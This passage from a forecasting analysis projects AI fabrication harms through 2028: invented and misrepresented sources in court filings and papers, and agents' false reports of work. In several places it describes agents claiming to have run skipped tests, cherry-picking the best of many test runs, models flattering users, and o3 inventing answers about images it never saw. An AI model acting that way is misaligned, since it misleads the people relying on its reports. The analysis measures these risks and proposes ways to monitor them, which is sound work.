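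For simplicity, the figures for court decisions count every entry as a fabrication, although some entries list no fabricated item. Real totals in the third case would be higher than 14 because courts would still catch some misrepresented sources.

The monthly count of recorded court decisions worldwide already seems to be below the second case. The 117 decisions recorded for the first 54 days of the fourth quarter come to about 65 a month. Late entries will raise that figure, but probably not to 120. Britain may be an exception, since Lee's tracker was still growing quickly this autumn.

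### Which input matters most?

The next table starts from the second case and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Result at the low end | Result at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Use (1.5 to 4.5) | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Escape rate (0.5 to 2) | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Error rate (0.04 to 1) | 0.1 | 3.3 |

Halving any input halves the result, but the error rate matters most by far because it could plausibly change the most. Neither use (AI's share of documents) nor the escape rate (the share of errors people miss) can exceed 100%. The error rate for invented sources could fall close to zero, because software can look up whether a source exists.

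Much of that range depends on how much AI drafting is done with tools that have built-in lookups. If that share were 50% instead of 90%, the error rate would fall to 0.16 instead of 0.04, and almost four times as many fabrications would reach finished work. Lookups included only in expensive legal products would therefore prevent far fewer fabrications than lookups in free chatbots.

Zhao and colleagues found that most invented references in scientific papers already pass moderation and peer review, so the share that goes uncaught can hardly rise. It could fall a lot if publishers looked up every reference.

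### Misrepresented sources and false reports

Misrepresented sources need a separate projection because lookups do not catch them. Models have also improved less at avoiding this problem, judging by Demir's results for OpenAI's small models.

False reports of work done, such as an agent's claim that it ran a test it skipped, are even harder to project because nobody publishes how many tasks people give to agents or how many reports are false. The fivefold and tenfold growth below is an assumption. Each cell multiplies use, error rate and escape rate, in that order.

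| | Use outruns accuracy | The two roughly cancel for invented sources | Automatic checking becomes standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented sources | 4.5 × 0.8 × 1.1 = 4.0 | 2.5 × 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.8 | 2.5 × 0.4 × 1.3 = 1.3 |
| False reports of work done | 10 × 1 × 1 = 10 | 5 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 3 | 5 × 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.5 |

Misrepresented sources become more common in all three cases. The third case assumes that half of AI drafting goes through a checker that reads each source and catches two thirds of the misreadings, about the share Claude Code caught on Liu's benchmark. Even this checking doesn't quite offset the growth in use. With the escape rate at 1.3, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.3 for the total to stay level.

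Flattery could make fabrication harms harder to reduce. Gubailovsky reports that of the 50 model behaviours Queen and Zou retested, nearly half have practically disappeared, but three have grown stronger, including the tendency to agree with the user. A model with this tendency might misread a case as supporting a lawyer's weak argument. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens in legal research.

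Suppose invented and misrepresented sources now do equal harm. In the third case, harm from invented sources falls by about 90% while harm from misrepresented ones rises by 30%, so total harm falls by only about 30%. In the second case, total harm rises by nearly 40% even though the number of invented sources stays level.

For agents, honesty about failure matters as much as skill. Hetzscholdt's *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* cites an OpenAI test in which the o3 model answered questions about deleted images 86.7% of the time. That model is old, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones. Hetzscholdt's explanation may still hold, which is that users notice and criticise a refusal, whereas a made-up answer looks like success.

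The first scenario for false reports assumes that agents keep failing as often as they do now, because people give them harder work, and that they don't become more likely to admit their failures. The third assumes that software routinely compares an agent's report with the log of what it did. This would catch an agent that says it ran a test when it didn't, but it might not catch one that ran the test 50 times and reported only the best result.

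### What to watch

Three measurements would help tell the cases apart. The last three columns give rough values for the end of 2028.

| | Latest figure | Use outruns accuracy | The two roughly cancel | Automatic checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court decisions a month, worldwide | 125 | 340 | 120 | 14 |
| Invented references per 10,000 biomedical papers | About 50 | 110 | 45 | 5 |
| Missing or misnamed cases on Liu's 92 prompts, free ChatGPT | 6.57% | 3.3% | 2% | 0.3% |

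If change is steady, the court figures would already differ clearly by autumn 2027, at about 200, 120 and 40 decisions a month. Charlotin adds many decisions late, so the counts are only comparable if each is made the same length of time after its quarter ends, for example three months.

The biomedical starting point of about 50 invented references per 10,000 papers comes from Topaz's audit. It found at least one fabricated reference in one of every 277 papers in early 2026, and affected papers had about 1.4 each over the whole audit. Zhao's method gives a starting point of about 1,400 per 10,000, so only repeated audits by the same method would show the trend. The projections leave out growth in the number of papers and assume that AI use spreads in science as it does in court filings. Because of publication delays, the biomedical figure could still rise in early 2027 even if the third case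 is starting to happen.

Rerunning Liu's prompts would give the earliest signal, because it doesn't require waiting for a court to notice a fabrication or a journal to publish. The rerun should cover the free chatbots of several companies, with and without search.

The share of court cases with a misrepresented source, 42% according to Demir, is also worth tracking. If that share rises while the total number of court cases falls, lookups are probably preventing invented sources but not misreadings. If both fall, it will be harder to tell why. Models may be misreading sources less often, or courts may be missing misrepresentations because they no longer find the invented cases that used to make them check the rest of the brief closely.

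There is no comparable public count of false reports by agents. AI companies could produce one by checking a random sample of reports against the agents' logs and publishing the share that do not match, with short and long tasks shown separately.
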